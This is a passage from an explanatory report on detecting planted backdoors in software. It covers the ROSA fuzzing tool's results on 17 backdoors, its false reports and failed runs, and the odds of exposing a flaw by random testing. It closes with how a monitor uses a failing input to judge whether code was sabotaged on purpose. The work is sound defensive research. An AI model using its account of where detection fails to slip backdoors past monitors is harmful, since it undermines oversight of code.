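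Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real backdoors from routers and server software. The other ten were artificial, and a researcher who hadn't worked on ROSA planted nine of them in a standard set of test programs. Each run could last up to eight hours on eight processor cores. ROSA found all 17 backdoors and succeeded in 156 of the 180 runs, taking an hour and a half on average. Stringer, an older tool that searches for suspicious text in compiled programs, found four.

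An expert has to judge whether the behaviour ROSA reports is legitimate. On average, they had to check seven inputs per backdoor, at about two minutes each. Kokkonis and colleagues didn't report a false-alarm rate for clean programs. But in ten runs on a router's web server, ROSA never triggered the backdoor, so every report was false, and an expert would have had about four to check per run. A clean program would probably produce a few false reports too.

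All 24 failed runs failed because the fuzzer never tried an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever the fuzzer did try one in other runs, ROSA flagged the behaviour as suspicious. With starting inputs better suited to the router's web server, seven of ten further runs succeeded. Kokkonis and colleagues left out the famous backdoor found in the compression software xz in 2024 because fuzzing couldn't have triggered it in a reasonable time.

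ROSA's results also apply to a particular kind of backdoor, which gives someone hidden access and so changes how the program uses the operating system. When a backdoor makes a program return a wrong answer, the tester needs a correct solution to compare outputs with, as in Sinha and colleagues' random searches.

The number of inputs determines how much reassurance such a comparison gives. If a share r of the generated inputs triggers the flaw, the chance that at least one of n independent inputs does so is

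1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the flaw, testing 1,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of finding it, and testing 30,000 has about a 95% chance. The tester doesn't know the chance per input in advance, so finding no difference never proves that a program is clean.

If the two programs give different outputs for a valid input, and the problem has only one right answer, then at least one program is wrong, though the error may not be intentional. Running the programs therefore raises the suspicion scores of both backdoored and accidentally buggy programs, which separates them from correct programs but not from each other. A monitor that is given the failing input only has to find the lines that caused the error and judge whether someone wrote them on purpose.
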